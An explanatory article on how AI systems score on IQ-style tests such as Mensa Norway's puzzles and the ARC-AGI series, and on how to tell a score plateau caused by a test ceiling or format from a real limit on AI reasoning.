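# Whether AI systems can get past a plateau in IQ-style scores, and how to judge claims that their reasoning has a limit

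## IQ scores, abstract reasoning tests and how the AI systems that take them work

Psychologists measure reasoning in people with puzzles that need very little knowledge. Researchers and hobbyists now give the same kinds of puzzle to AI systems, mostly to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most of the attention goes to ordinary IQ tests and to ARC-AGI. The IQ tests include the picture puzzles that Mensa Norway, a branch of the high-IQ society, puts online. ARC-AGI is a series of benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems) whose designers look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines. When scores on such tests stop rising for a while, some observers conclude that AI has reached a plateau, and a few conclude that current designs can't reason beyond a certain level. Whether the scores support these conclusions depends a good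 deal on how they were produced and on exactly what system took the test.

### How test makers produce a deviation IQ

An IQ score shows how a person ranks against the wider population. The raw score, which is the number of questions the person gets right, means little by itself because it depends on how hard the test is. So the publisher first gives the test to a norming sample, a large group that resembles the wider population in age, sex, region and education, and works out how many people in it scored below each raw score.

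Lenhard, Lenhard and Gary (2019), in *Continuous norming of psychometric tests*, describe the usual conversion. The share of the sample below a given raw score is its percentile. The publisher finds where that percentile falls on a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and reads off z, the distance from the average in standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread). The last step only changes the units:

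IQ = 100 + 15z

Suppose a publisher tries a 40-question test on 1,000 people, and 840 of them get fewer than 29 right. A score of 29 is then at the 84th percentile, which on the bell curve is one standard deviation above the mean (z = 1), or an IQ of 115. If the publisher had tried the test on 1,000 physics students instead, the same 29 correct answers might have given an IQ of 95. Psychologists call this kind of score a deviation IQ, to distinguish it from the older kind, which was calculated by dividing a child's "mental age" by their real age.

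Some publishers skip the ranking and rescale the raw scores to a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. *The GRoNC* (Timmerman, De Bildt and Urban, 2025), a set of reporting guidelines for test makers, distinguishes the two methods. Rescaling keeps the shape of the raw score distribution, while ranking forces the scores onto a bell curve, and the resulting numbers usually support only statements of order. An IQ of 130 is higher than one of 115, but the difference between them may not represent as much ability as the difference between 100 and 115. A graph of AI scores over time can therefore flatten in IQ points without the underlying ability levelling off.

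What an IQ does give, reliably, is rarity.

| IQ | z | Share of people at or above it |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1.0 | about 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2.0 | about 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3.0 | about 1 in 740 |
| 151 | 3.4 | about 1 in 3,000 |

The numbers in the right-hand column grow quickly, so norming samples include very few people with the highest scores. In a sample of 1,000, one or two people should reach 145 and probably nobody will reach 151. A publisher can still print 151 in its conversion table, but only by extending the curve past the scores of the people it tested. Russell Warne, a psychologist and the chief scientist of Riot IQ, which sells an online IQ test, says in *The IQ Bell Curve Explained* that tests stop measuring precisely somewhere in the 150s because norming samples have too few people at that level. He has professional samples of several thousand in mind. Tests normed on smaller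 samples lose precision at lower scores.

Even in the middle of the range, a single score is imprecise. Warne gives a typical measurement error of about 3 points, so a reported score of 115 very likely means a true score between 109 and 121. A five-point difference between two sittings may be due to measurement error alone.

Timmerman and colleagues distinguish a test's target population, the people to whom it may properly be given, from its reference population, the people with whom the score compares them. A language model belongs to neither. One can still look up its raw score in the table to see how many people would have got fewer answers right. But when a person scores 130, decades of research on people also support a guess about how that person will do at other mental work, and we would have to check whether that research applies to a machine before using it to make the same guess.

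### Matrix puzzles and fluid reasoning

Full IQ tests cover vocabulary, arithmetic, memory for digits and speed. The tests people give to AI systems rely heavily on one kind of puzzle, the matrix. It is usually a three-by-three grid of simple drawings with the bottom right cell empty, and the test taker has to work out what belongs there.

Here is a small example in words. Each cell contains one or two shapes, with an arrow in the corner. The top row has a circle, then a square, then a circle and a square together, and its arrows point up, right and down. The middle row has a cross, then a dot, then a cross and a dot together, and its arrows point right, down and left. The bottom row has a triangle with an arrow pointing down, then a star with an arrow pointing left, then the blank. In each row, the third cell combines the shapes from the first two, and the arrow makes a quarter turn clockwise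 from one cell to the next. So the missing cell contains a triangle, a star and an arrow pointing up. Someone who finds the rule for the shapes but not the rule for the arrow gets the item wrong.

In *Development and Validation of the Open Matrices Item Bank*, Koch, Spinath and colleagues (2022) built 220 puzzles from six rules: adding shapes, subtracting them, rotating them, keeping only the shapes that two cells share, keeping only those they don't share, and requiring every row to contain the same set. They combined between one and five rules per puzzle and gave the puzzles to about 2,560 applicants to German medical schools. Puzzles with more rules were harder, with a correlation of 0.53, but knowing which rules a puzzle contained explained only about a third of the variation in difficulty. Koch and colleagues mention earlier work that explained 87% by adding visual features, such as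 how the drawing is organised and how much it contains, so part of the difficulty for people is visual.

Most matrix tests are multiple choice, so a test taker can compare the options, eliminate the odd ones and reach the right answer without finding the rule. Koch and colleagues prevented this by making applicants assemble the answer from 20 parts.

Psychologists like these puzzles because they come close to isolating fluid reasoning, which is working out the rule in an unfamiliar problem without relying on learned knowledge. A matrix has no words in it, unlike a vocabulary question, which mostly measures what someone has already learned. *The matrix reasoning item bank (MaRs-IB)*, which presents another free set of puzzles, gives a further reason: people typically aren't trained or taught in abstract reasoning. Matrix scores also correlate with other measures, including school achievement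 and college entrance exam scores. Zorowitz, Chierchia and colleagues (2023), in *An item response theory analysis of the matrix reasoning item bank (MaRs-IB)*, call matrix tasks "strong (albeit impure)" indicators of general intelligence, which seems about right.

All of this depends on the puzzle being unfamiliar. Warne (2026), in *IQ Test Questions*, cites a meta-analysis of 107 samples and 134,436 test takers in which retesting raised scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation, or nearly four IQ points. Scores rose more when people were coached or given identical questions. Warne attributes the gain to familiarity, not higher intelligence. People gained this much after seeing one earlier test, whereas a language model may have read a great many puzzles along with their solutions.

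### The three ARC-AGI tests

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet published a test in this tradition meant for both machines and people, in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He called it the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, and it is now known as ARC-AGI-1. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can learn whatever a person can.

A task in ARC-AGI-1 consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average, with each grid no larger than 30 by 30. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. For example, the rule might make a half-finished pattern symmetrical, or extend a diagonal line until it bounces off an obstacle. The test taker then gets a new input grid and has to produce the output, choosing its height and width and filling each cell with one of ten colours. One wrong cell makes the answer wrong, though Chollet allowed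 three tries. The tasks assume only knowledge that Chollet considered close to innate: that objects hold together and persist, how to count to about ten, simple geometry and the idea of a goal.

Chollet's test provides no answer options, so a system can't use them as a shortcut, as it can on a multiple-choice matrix test. The score is the percentage of tasks solved. Unlike an IQ, it isn't based on a norming sample, and there is no sound way to convert one into the other. Chollet acknowledged that nobody had yet established what a score on his test would predict about performance on anything else.

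Most ARC-AGI-1 tasks need only one or two steps of reasoning, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the ARC-AGI series. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) keeps the grid format but introduces tasks that take more steps. In one, the solver must crop the picture to a framed area, rescale the coloured shapes, and fit each into the matching hole. In others, each step depends on the result of the previous one, or a detail of the grid determines which version of a rule applies. People who were tested took an average of 2.7 minutes per task.

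The developers describe every ARC-AGI-2 task as solvable by humans, by which they mean only that at least two of their testers solved each one. Across all attempts, testers got about two thirds of the answers right.

The third test drops the examples. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that now runs the series, introduces a set of 135 small computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo, and a click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The player has to work out both by trying actions and watching what changes, then reach the goal, over a series of levels in which later ones combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The game waits for each move, so reaction speed doesn't matter. About ten members of the public try each game, and the foundation keeps it only if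 at least two of them finish.

Scoring changes as well. The foundation counts moves and compares them with a human baseline, under the name Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. For each level the system completes,

level score = (the smaller of 1.15 and h/a)²

where h is the number of moves in the human baseline and a is the number the AI system made. Thinking is free: only moves that act on the game count. If the human baseline is 10 moves and the system takes 20, it gets 25% for the level. If it takes 100, it gets (10/100)², which is 1%. (In official runs the last case can't arise, because the foundation stops a system at five times the human count, where a completed level is still worth 4%.) The baseline is the upper-median player among people seeing the game for the first time; if four people finish a level, that is the third fastest. The foundation originally used the second-best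 player, and explains in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* that this let a single lucky run set the standard.

Sources differ slightly on the cap. The paper's formula above limits the ratio to 1.15 and then squares it, so a level can score up to 1.32. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* limits the level score itself to 1.15. The difference affects only systems that play more efficiently than the human baseline.

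Each game's score is then a weighted average of its level scores, with level 5 counting five times as much as level 1, and the final result is the average over all games. The squaring and averaging make a middling RHAE hard to interpret, because very different systems can get the same score. A system that finishes every game but always needs twice the human number of moves scores 25%, and so does one that matches the human baseline in a quarter of the games and scores zero in the rest.

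### What sits the test

Nearly all the AI systems that take these tests use a transformer, a neural network design from 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce the next token, it passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers, each of which does a round of arithmetic. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. The number of layers doesn't grow when the question gets harder, and mathematical arguments about what transformers can't compute start from this fact.

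In the first stage of training, developers adjust the network until it predicts text well across an enormous body of writing. The result is called a base model. It can continue a passage plausibly and often answer a question, but its training did not reward it for getting problems right. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, the main way to improve models from 2019 to 2024 was to scale up this stage.

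A chain of thought is the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. For the matrix above, it might read, "The third cell combines the shapes of the first two, and the arrow makes a quarter turn each time, so the answer is triangle, star, arrow up." Researchers found in 2022 that prompting a model to write such steps improved its answers. Writing the steps should help because every token the model writes becomes part of its input, so it can write down a partial result and build on it later. Each token goes through the same number of layers, so a longer text also gets more computation in total.

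A reasoning model is a language model further trained to write out steps before it answers. Typically, the developer has the model make many attempts at problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics or programming, then adjusts it to make the kinds of attempts that reach correct answers more likely. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first prominent example. The strongest models of 2026 are reasoning models.

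Test-time compute is the computation a system uses while answering, rather than during training. A system uses more of it when it produces a longer chain of thought, or makes many attempts and chooses among them. The amount can greatly affect scores. Chollet and colleagues report that a preview of o3, the successor to o1, scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 at an estimated cost of 200 dollars per task and 88% at about 20,000 dollars per task. Quoting either score without its cost makes little sense.

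A harness is the software around the model during a test. It controls what the model sees, what information it keeps from earlier turns and which tools it may use. This is useful in games such as ARC-AGI-3, where a single frame has 4,096 cells and a plain record of past frames soon exceeds the amount of text a model can take in at once. A team at Duke University built a harness in which the model writes short Python programs to search its own history of moves. The foundation excludes such additions from its official leaderboard and gives every model the same brief prompt, because it holds that a generally intelligent system shouldn't need help built for a particular test.

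That rule is defensible, but the line between model and harness shifts over time. The foundation notes that chain of thought began as an external addition to GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, made by outside researchers, and that OpenAI later built it into o1. When someone says that "the model" can't do something, the limit may come from missing software that somebody will add next year.

### What "AI has plateaued" can mean

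People use the sentence for at least three different claims, and slide between them.

A plateau can mean that the best score on a test hasn't risen over some period. This is a claim about past scores, so dated results from the same test, under the same conditions, are enough to settle it.

A plateau in scores can mean that the test has no higher score to give. On a 40-question test, everyone who answers all 40 correctly gets the top IQ in the table, including someone who could have answered 40 harder questions. This top score is the test ceiling, and the test sets it at the same level for every test-taker. ARC-AGI-1 has the same problem. Chollet and colleagues observe that people at the higher end of the intelligence range could solve over 97% of its tasks without much effort, which leaves almost no room to tell such people apart.

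A plateau can also mean that this kind of system has a level it will never pass, however much training or computation it gets. This capability limit is a far stronger claim than the other two, since it covers models nobody has built yet. Flat scores don't establish it. The best ARC-AGI-1 scores were still only around 34% in early 2024, after base models had grown more than 10,000-fold. They rose quickly once developers put more work into test-time methods, so only one approach had stalled.

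Suppose two companies each test a model on the 40 questions in January and its successor in June. At one company both models get all 40 right, and at the other both get 22. The first company can't tell from the test whether its new model is better, because a perfect score leaves no room for improvement. The test's ceiling doesn't explain the second company's result, since its model could still have gained 18 points. But the June model may have run with less computation or received a poor rendering of the drawings, or the developers may have spent the five months working on something else. Until someone rules those out, a limit on what the design can do is only one of several possible explanations.

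## Establishing what the scores show: AI results on IQ tests from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's o3 scored an IQ of 136 on a public set of puzzles in April 2025. The company's GPT-5.6 also scored 136 in July 2026, but on a private set, where o3 had scored only 116. Comparing the two scores of 136 without accounting for the different puzzles could make it look as if AI had made no progress in fifteen months.

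Both scores come from TrackingAI, the website that most news stories about the IQ of AI systems use as their source. Maxim Lott, an American journalist, runs it. Each week he gives the Mensa Norway test to more than 30 systems, according to 网易's *门萨智商测试被AI考爆了！151满分登顶，99.97%人类被碾压* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal NetEase. Some systems get the pictures and others get a description in words, and this difference can also change a score by 30 points or more. Two scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same puzzles in the same format.

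### How TrackingAI produces a score

Mensa Norway's *IQ Test* has 35 picture puzzles that get progressively harder, and people have 25 minutes to complete it. Each puzzle is worth one point and wrong answers aren't penalized, so guessing is better than leaving a puzzle blank. The site reports scores between 85 and 145 and includes a warning that the test is no substitute for a professional one.

Lott first showed the pictures to chatbots in February 2024, and they all failed. Google's Gemini Advanced answered the first and easiest puzzle by inventing an equation, A + B = C, although the puzzle has no equations. When Lott read ChatGPT-4's answers, he noticed that it sometimes reasoned correctly but chose the wrong option because it had misread the drawing. So he described all 35 puzzles in words, aiming to be precise enough that a smart blind person could draw them. Lott reports in *AIs ranked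 by IQ* (2024) that with these descriptions ChatGPT-4, which had been unscoreable, averaged 13 right answers over two attempts, for an IQ of 85.

Mensa Norway gives nobody less than 85, so Lott had to extend the scale for the weaker systems. Each question was worth 3 points near the bottom of the scale, and he continued downwards at that rate. The same rate applies at the top, where 34 right answers give 148 and 35 give 151. All of these scores fit one formula:

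TrackingAI score = 46 + 3 × (number of right answers)

Someone who picks at random from six options will get 5.8 of the 35 right on average. The formula converts this to 63.5, the figure Lott gives for pure guessing.

TrackingAI's formula converts the number of right answers into IQ points, so a plateau in the public score can't come from the ranking method. If the score stays level for six months, the systems are solving the same number of puzzles. Three extra points near the top probably take more ability than three near the bottom, since the last puzzles are the hardest. Scores of 148 and 151 come from the formula rather than from comparing AI systems with people, since Mensa Norway gives people at most 145.

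The Mensa puzzles are public, so AI companies may have trained their models on them. Lott therefore wrote a second set and kept it offline. He designed it to be about as hard as the Mensa test, according to *AI took a huge leap in IQ*.

The published score on either set is the average of a system's last seven runs. Averaging reduces the effect of lucky guesses, but not the effect of which puzzles are on the test, because all seven runs use the same ones. A system that can solve 86% of puzzles of this kind will average 30 right out of 35, a score of 136, but on a new set of 35 it could easily get 28 or 32, which would be 130 or 142. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* notes that TrackingAI released no margin of error with its April 2025 scores. Scores also drift between reports, as when Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 141 in April 2026 to 145 in September. I would therefore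 hesitate to read anything into a gap of less than five points.

### The record on each set

| Date | System | Public set | Offline set |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | ChatGPT-4 | 85 | – |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 | just over 100 | – |
| September 2024 | o1 | about 120 | – |
| April 2025 | o3 | 136 | 116 |
| September 2025 | best system that month | about 140 | about 125 |
| November 2025 | Grok-4 | – | 126 |
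| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 150 | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | – | 130 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 136 |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | 151 | – |

On the public set, the weakest system of March 2024 got six puzzles right, as many as guessing would give. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3, scored just above the human average. Lott concluded at the time that AI lacked the general intelligence people have. FinTech Futures' *Cartoon* reports that he also predicted a model would get every question right in another four to ten years.

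OpenAI's o1 answered 25 of the 35 questions correctly in September 2024, and o3 answered 30 correctly the following April, for a score of 136. A year later, CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* reported a score of 150, equivalent to two wrong answers in seven complete runs. By late September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had answered all 35 correctly seven times in a row. Newer models can only tie with them, because the maximum score is 151.

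Scores on the offline set have been lower throughout, possibly because some models had seen the public puzzles. The best offline score rose from o3's 116 to about 125 by September 2025. In November, IBTimes UK's *Grok-4 Hits 126 IQ and Challenges Gemini 3 Pro* (2025) put xAI's Grok-4 in second place at 126, just behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro. That must be an offline score, since o3 had passed 126 on the public set seven months earlier. In July 2026, several versions of GPT-5.6 scored 136. *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site ETtoday, lists Claude Fable 5 next at 130, with Claude Opus 4.8 and a smaller GPT-5.6 model between 117 and 123.

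### Two flat stretches

The first plateau lasted from the release of Claude 3 in March 2024 to the release of o1 in September. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* says that models had made little progress on the test during that time. Because the best system was still scoring around the human average, someone could easily have argued that language models could copy ordinary reasoning from their training text but not surpass it.

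The plateau ended when OpenAI turned to reasoning models. With o1, the best score rose by about 20 points, equivalent to solving six or seven more puzzles. The newsletter What's brewing in AI reported that every model did worse on the offline set, but o1 still had a large lead. Leaked answers are therefore unlikely to explain the jump. Lott, who had doubted AI's general intelligence half a year earlier, wrote of a massive breakthrough.

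The second stretch, on the offline set, is less flat than the coverage suggests. The best score rose from 116 to about 125 and then to 130, although no model crossed 130 for a year. 凤凰网's *GPT-5.6智商首破130天才线！比99%人类聪明* (2026), from the Chinese portal ifeng, describes one flagship model after another, starting with o3, getting stuck just below 130 during that year, but o3 was 14 points short. Improvement did slow, with the best score rising about 9 points between April and September 2025 and then only about 5 more before GPT-5.6 arrived.

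GPT-5.6 was a new family of models, but it didn't introduce a new kind of model as o1 had. If each puzzle in Lott's offline set is also worth 3 points, GPT-5.6 led Claude Fable 5 by two puzzles.

Part of the slowdown may be due to how good o3 was. Jaš (2025), in *IQ Progression of Large Language Models*, fitted straight lines to TrackingAI's best monthly scores from May 2024 to September 2025. The method is rough, and the line for the public set reaches 160 by May 2026, which is impossible because it would require 38 correct answers out of 35. The line for the offline set is more useful. It passes through 100 in April 2025, when o3 scored 116, and reaches 140 in June 2026, a month before GPT-5.6 scored 136. So o3 was well ahead of the trend, and later models improved slowly while the trend caught up. Progress measured from an unusually good model will tend to show a plateau.

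Progress on a broader measure of AI ability sped up while progress on Lott's offline puzzles was slowing. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index, whose values look like IQs but aren't based on human norms. The index's top score rose from 147.1 in April 2025 to 150.3 in October, and to 158.6 by March 2026.

### Puzzles in words and puzzles in pictures

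For about two years, the format of the puzzles mattered as much as the choice of model. In April 2025, o1 Pro scored 122 on the public set when the puzzles were given in words and 86 when they were given as pictures, a difference of twelve puzzles. On the offline set, it scored 107 with words and 97 with pictures. Two months later, Voronoi (2025), a site for data graphics, listed the image versions of GPT-4o at 63 and Grok-3 Think at 60, which is no better than guessing.

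CryptoSlate suggested that training a model on images might make its reasoning less efficient. Lott's observation about ChatGPT-4 suggests a simpler explanation, that the models misread the drawings. Either way, anyone who tested only the image versions in mid-2025 would have badly underestimated how well these models could reason about the same puzzles.

The text versions raise the opposite worry, that they make the puzzles easier. Describing a matrix in words requires deciding what counts as a shape and which details to mention, and that is part of what makes the puzzle hard for people. A high text score might therefore partly reflect the work Lott did in writing the descriptions.

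That worry has mostly gone away as the gap has closed. In April 2026, the image version of GPT-5.4 Pro scored 145, according to Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026), 5 points below the 150 reported for the model that month. In July, GPT-5.6 scored 136 on the offline set with or without pictures. In September, GPT-6 Astra got its perfect public score from the pictures alone, without descriptions.

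### Whether the score is an IQ

A person's IQ is informative because people who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others. Clearer Thinking's *Beyond simple intelligence tests* describes a study that gave people a wide range of tasks and found that scores on nearly all of them were positively correlated with each other. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, a weighted average of the task scores that accounts for much of the variation between people. A matrix test is a quick way to estimate this factor.

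Early chatbots didn't fit this pattern. In March 2023, a Finnish specialist in psychological assessment gave ChatGPT the verbal parts of the Wechsler test, a standard IQ test for adults. According to 网易, it scored 155 but then couldn't name the father of Sebastian's children. A year later, the best chatbots were still failing matrix puzzles in picture form. A person who scored that high on the verbal parts and failed the matrix puzzles would be extraordinarily rare.

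Some people conclude that it makes no sense to talk about an AI's IQ. Psychologists chose the tasks in IQ tests because they are informative about people, but AI systems acquire abilities in a very different order. Computers beat the world chess champion decades before they could hold a conversation, and chatbots wrote rhyming poems before they could reliably count the letters in a word. *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ* describes a hypothetical "football quotient" with a written part and a physical part. Among people, the two scores would probably correlate, since those who know the game well have often played it. A language model could get full marks on the written part, but you couldn't infer from that whether it could kick a ball.

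AI systems might still have a general factor, in the sense that models good at one thing tend to be good at others. This is hard to test because newer models are better at almost everything. Suppose two old models score 20 and 25 in mathematics and 25 and 20 in programming, while two new ones score 80 and 85 in mathematics and 85 and 80 in programming. Across all four models, the two skills have a correlation of 0.99, which looks like strong evidence for a general factor, but within each generation the correlation is −1. The factor in this example reflects the release date, and it wouldn't help anyone choose between the two new models.

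Epoch AI's results show a little of this pattern. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra's score of 170 in mathematics is a record, but Fable leads in software engineering by 167 to 164. These differences are small next to the 11-point gain on the index from o3 to GPT-5.4 Pro. Two models are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that a general score is better for separating this year's models from last year's than for ranking the current leaders.

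It is also unclear how well a high general score predicts performance in ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch's staff do. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, though most employers would expect better work from a person who had outscored nearly everyone on every available test.

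An AI system's score can also depend on settings that have no equivalent in a person, which makes it hard to say which score would be its IQ. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports on a study of a chatbot with several answering modes. The precise mode was best at strict logical sequences but not overall, and the balanced mode did worst. When the researchers had several AI programs criticise and revise each other's answers, the score also changed depending on which programs were in the team.

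### The AI IQ site

In May 2026, the engineer and investor Ryan Shea tried to get around the narrowness of matrix puzzles with a site named AI IQ, which gives estimated IQs to more than 50 language models. VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* (2026) describes the method. Shea takes 12 benchmarks and sorts them into four groups: abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2), mathematics, programming and academic knowledge. He converts each benchmark result into an IQ, and the final score is the plain average of the four groups:

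IQ = ¼ (abstract + mathematical + programming + academic)

By this measure, GPT-5.5 led in mid-May with about 136, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 132 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 131. GPT-4 Turbo, from late 2023, scored about 75.

Supporters like having one readable chart instead of a dozen leaderboards, and one said the ranking matched his own experience of the models. The most common objection is that AI abilities are too uneven for an average to mean much. One critic pointed out that GPT-5.5 had run out of room to improve on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, yet still failed half the time on ClockBench, a test of reading clocks. Averaging does hide such differences, since a model that scores 160 in two groups and 100 in the other two gets the same 130 as a model that scores 130 in all four.

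The conversion from benchmark results to IQs is a bigger problem for judging a plateau. No norming sample has taken these 12 benchmarks, so Shea sets the conversion curves by hand. He also limits how much the easier benchmarks, and those whose questions may have leaked, can add to a score. These precautions are sensible, but they make the slope of the final graph depend partly on his choices. With different curves, the same results could show a plateau or a surge. The site displays the shape of each curve, but Shea hasn't published the raw data or the exact formulas, so outsiders can't easily check how much his choices matter.

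AI IQ lowers a model's score when some benchmark results are missing, so that no company gains by skipping a hard test. A new model's score may therefore start low and rise as results come in, even though the model itself has not changed.

TrackingAI's scores are narrower, which makes them easier to interpret here. Lott has used the same 35 public puzzles since 2024, so a rise in the score means that a system solved more of them, whether or not AI systems have a general factor and whether or not "IQ" is the right name for the result. The scores can support a claim that progress on matrix puzzles stalled for six months in 2024, but a claim that AI as a whole stalled needs evidence from other tests. For the slow stretch of 2025 and 2026, Epoch's index is evidence against a general stall.

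## Checking whether the test has run out of hard questions

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra have seven perfect Mensa Norway runs in a row, so a graph of the best public score cannot rise any further, however good later models are. Anyone judging a claim that AI has stopped improving should first rule out this kind of plateau. It is easy to miss because a test usually stops separating strong systems well before one of them gets a perfect score.

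### The last few Mensa Norway puzzles

Mensa Norway's scores for people stop at 145, but TrackingAI's scale continues to 148 for a system that makes one mistake and 151 for one that makes none. If Mensa Norway converts correct answers to scores in the same way up to 145, a person who solves 33 puzzles gets the same score as one who solves all 35. According to 网易, TrackingAI's chart marks 151 as the highest possible score "for now".

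Only a few of the 35 puzzles separate the leading systems. 网易 reports that nearly every system solves the first ten, while only five had solved puzzle 35 and only two had solved puzzle 33, presumably the two with perfect scores. Mensa Norway arranges the puzzles from easy to hard for people, but the order of difficulty isn't quite the same for AI systems, since fewer of them solved puzzle 33 than puzzle 35.

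Tests for people can also run out of hard questions. *Uncommonly Difficult IQ Tests*, an article on the writer Gwern's website, estimates that only one or two questions may separate an IQ of 145 from one of 150.

### What a perfect score hides

Suppose three systems differ in how reliably they solve puzzles of this kind. If a system solves each puzzle with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all 35 right with probability p³⁵.

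| Chance of solving each puzzle | Mistakes per 100 puzzles | Chance of 35 out of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5 | 17% |
| 0.98 | 2 | 49% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 70% |

The weakest of the three makes five times as many mistakes as the strongest, but still gets a perfect score about one time in six. Someone who sees only the perfect score can't tell which system produced it.

Seven perfect runs on the same 35 puzzles are weaker evidence than 245 independent correct answers would be, because a model that finds the rule in a puzzle one week will probably find it again the next. If the answers were independent, even the strongest system in the table would get all 245 right only about 9% of the time, and the weakest almost never would.

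An extreme case is a system that always solves 95% of all such puzzles and always fails on the other 5%. A set of 35 has a 17% chance of including none of the puzzles it fails on. If so, the system will score 35 on every run. Repeating the test shows that its answers are stable, but adds nothing to what the first run showed about its performance on other puzzles.

A perfect score on 35 puzzles can't rule out a failure rate of 8% at the usual 95% level of confidence, because a system that fails on 8% of such puzzles will still get all 35 right about one time in twenty. A perfect score on 245 different puzzles would lower that figure to about 1.2%. TrackingAI would learn more about the leading models from one new set of puzzles than from another year of weekly runs on the old one.

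Stability is worth measuring for its own sake, though, and the leading models can still improve on it. In November 2026, Google DeepMind introduced Humanity's First Exam, which consists of easy questions. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) explains that the exam measures how often a model gets such questions right every time. The best score was 92.4%, by a model from another company. *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability* (Levytam, 2026) adds that the exam also changes the questions slightly, which makes it harder to pass by repeating a memorised answer. Easy questions become difficult when a model has to answer them consistently, because a model that gets a question right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of getting it right a hundred times in a row.

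### Why measurement error grows near the top

Psychologists have a standard model for the relation between ability and difficulty, called item response theory. It places test takers and puzzles on a single scale. Each test taker has an ability θ, each puzzle has a difficulty b, and the chance of a right answer depends on the distance between them:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The larger a is, the more steeply the chance rises around that point. Multiple-choice tests need an extra term for lucky guesses, but it doesn't affect the argument here.

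A puzzle is most informative when its outcome is hard to predict. If a system is almost certain to solve it, the tester learns very little from a right answer. In this model, the information from one puzzle is a²P(1 − P), which is largest at P = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as P approaches 1. The tester adds up the information from all the puzzles to get I, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1/√I.

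Suppose a test has 35 equally difficult puzzles, with a = 1. The standard error is 0.34 for a system with an even chance of solving each puzzle, 0.56 for one that solves 90% of them, and 1.21 for one that solves 98%. The error at 98% is about three and a half times the error at even odds. Warne's figure of about 3 IQ points is for typical scores, and the error on a very high score is larger.

A perfect score is even worse, because the usual method can't give a finite estimate of ability. That method picks the ability level, θ, that makes the observed answers most likely. After 35 right answers out of 35, raising θ always makes them a little more likely. A publisher has to add an assumption or simply print a maximum.

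### Why human norms fail there too

Harder puzzles would reduce the error, but they wouldn't be enough to make an IQ score of 160 trustworthy, because norming samples contain so few people at that level. A sample of 2,000 would contain, on average, only about 0.7 people above 151, and roughly half of such samples would have no one above that score.

At 160, the expected number falls to 0.06. Finding ten people at that level would take more than 300,000 test takers, which fits Warne's estimate that validating such scores would require several hundred thousand. He gives 160 as the practical limit of professional tests, but writes that most, including the Wechsler tests, cap scores around 145.

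Some enthusiasts have written tests meant to measure higher IQs. *Uncommonly Difficult IQ Tests* describes the idea as making questions so hard that geniuses get only average scores. *What is the highest IQ ever recorded?* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the columnist Marilyn vos Savant scored 186 on one of these, the Mega Test. But harder questions aren't enough to make such scores reliable. *What Is the Highest IQ Ever Recorded?* (Warne, 2026) points out that people often take these tests unsupervised, and that very few people in the norming samples have scores anywhere near the ones the tests report.

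Vos Savant is better known for an IQ of 228, a mental-age score from a test she took at ten. A deviation IQ of 228 would be 8.53 standard deviations above the mean, and Dolan cites the psychologist Andrew Colman's calculation that fewer than one person in 100 quadrillion would reach it. Guinness dropped its "Highest IQ" record in 1990 because it considered tests too unreliable at that level.

Even a test with unlimited questions would have a maximum score if its scores represented rarity among humans. About eight billion people are alive, so the rarest possible rank is one in eight billion. On the bell curve, that is 6.33 standard deviations above the mean, or an IQ of about 195. An IQ of 200 would correspond to one person in 76 billion, more than nine times the number of people alive. Once an AI system beats everyone at a task, it scores about 195, and the scale can't show further improvement.

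### Telling a ceiling from a stall

By mid-November 2026, ten entries in ARC Prize's *Results* had scored exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and no entry had scored higher. The ten came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the first was Claude Fable 5, in June. Between June and November, the best score among these ten entries on the harder ARC-AGI-2 rose from 89.2% to 95.8%, so the models were still improving at this kind of puzzle even though their ARC-AGI-1 scores did not change.

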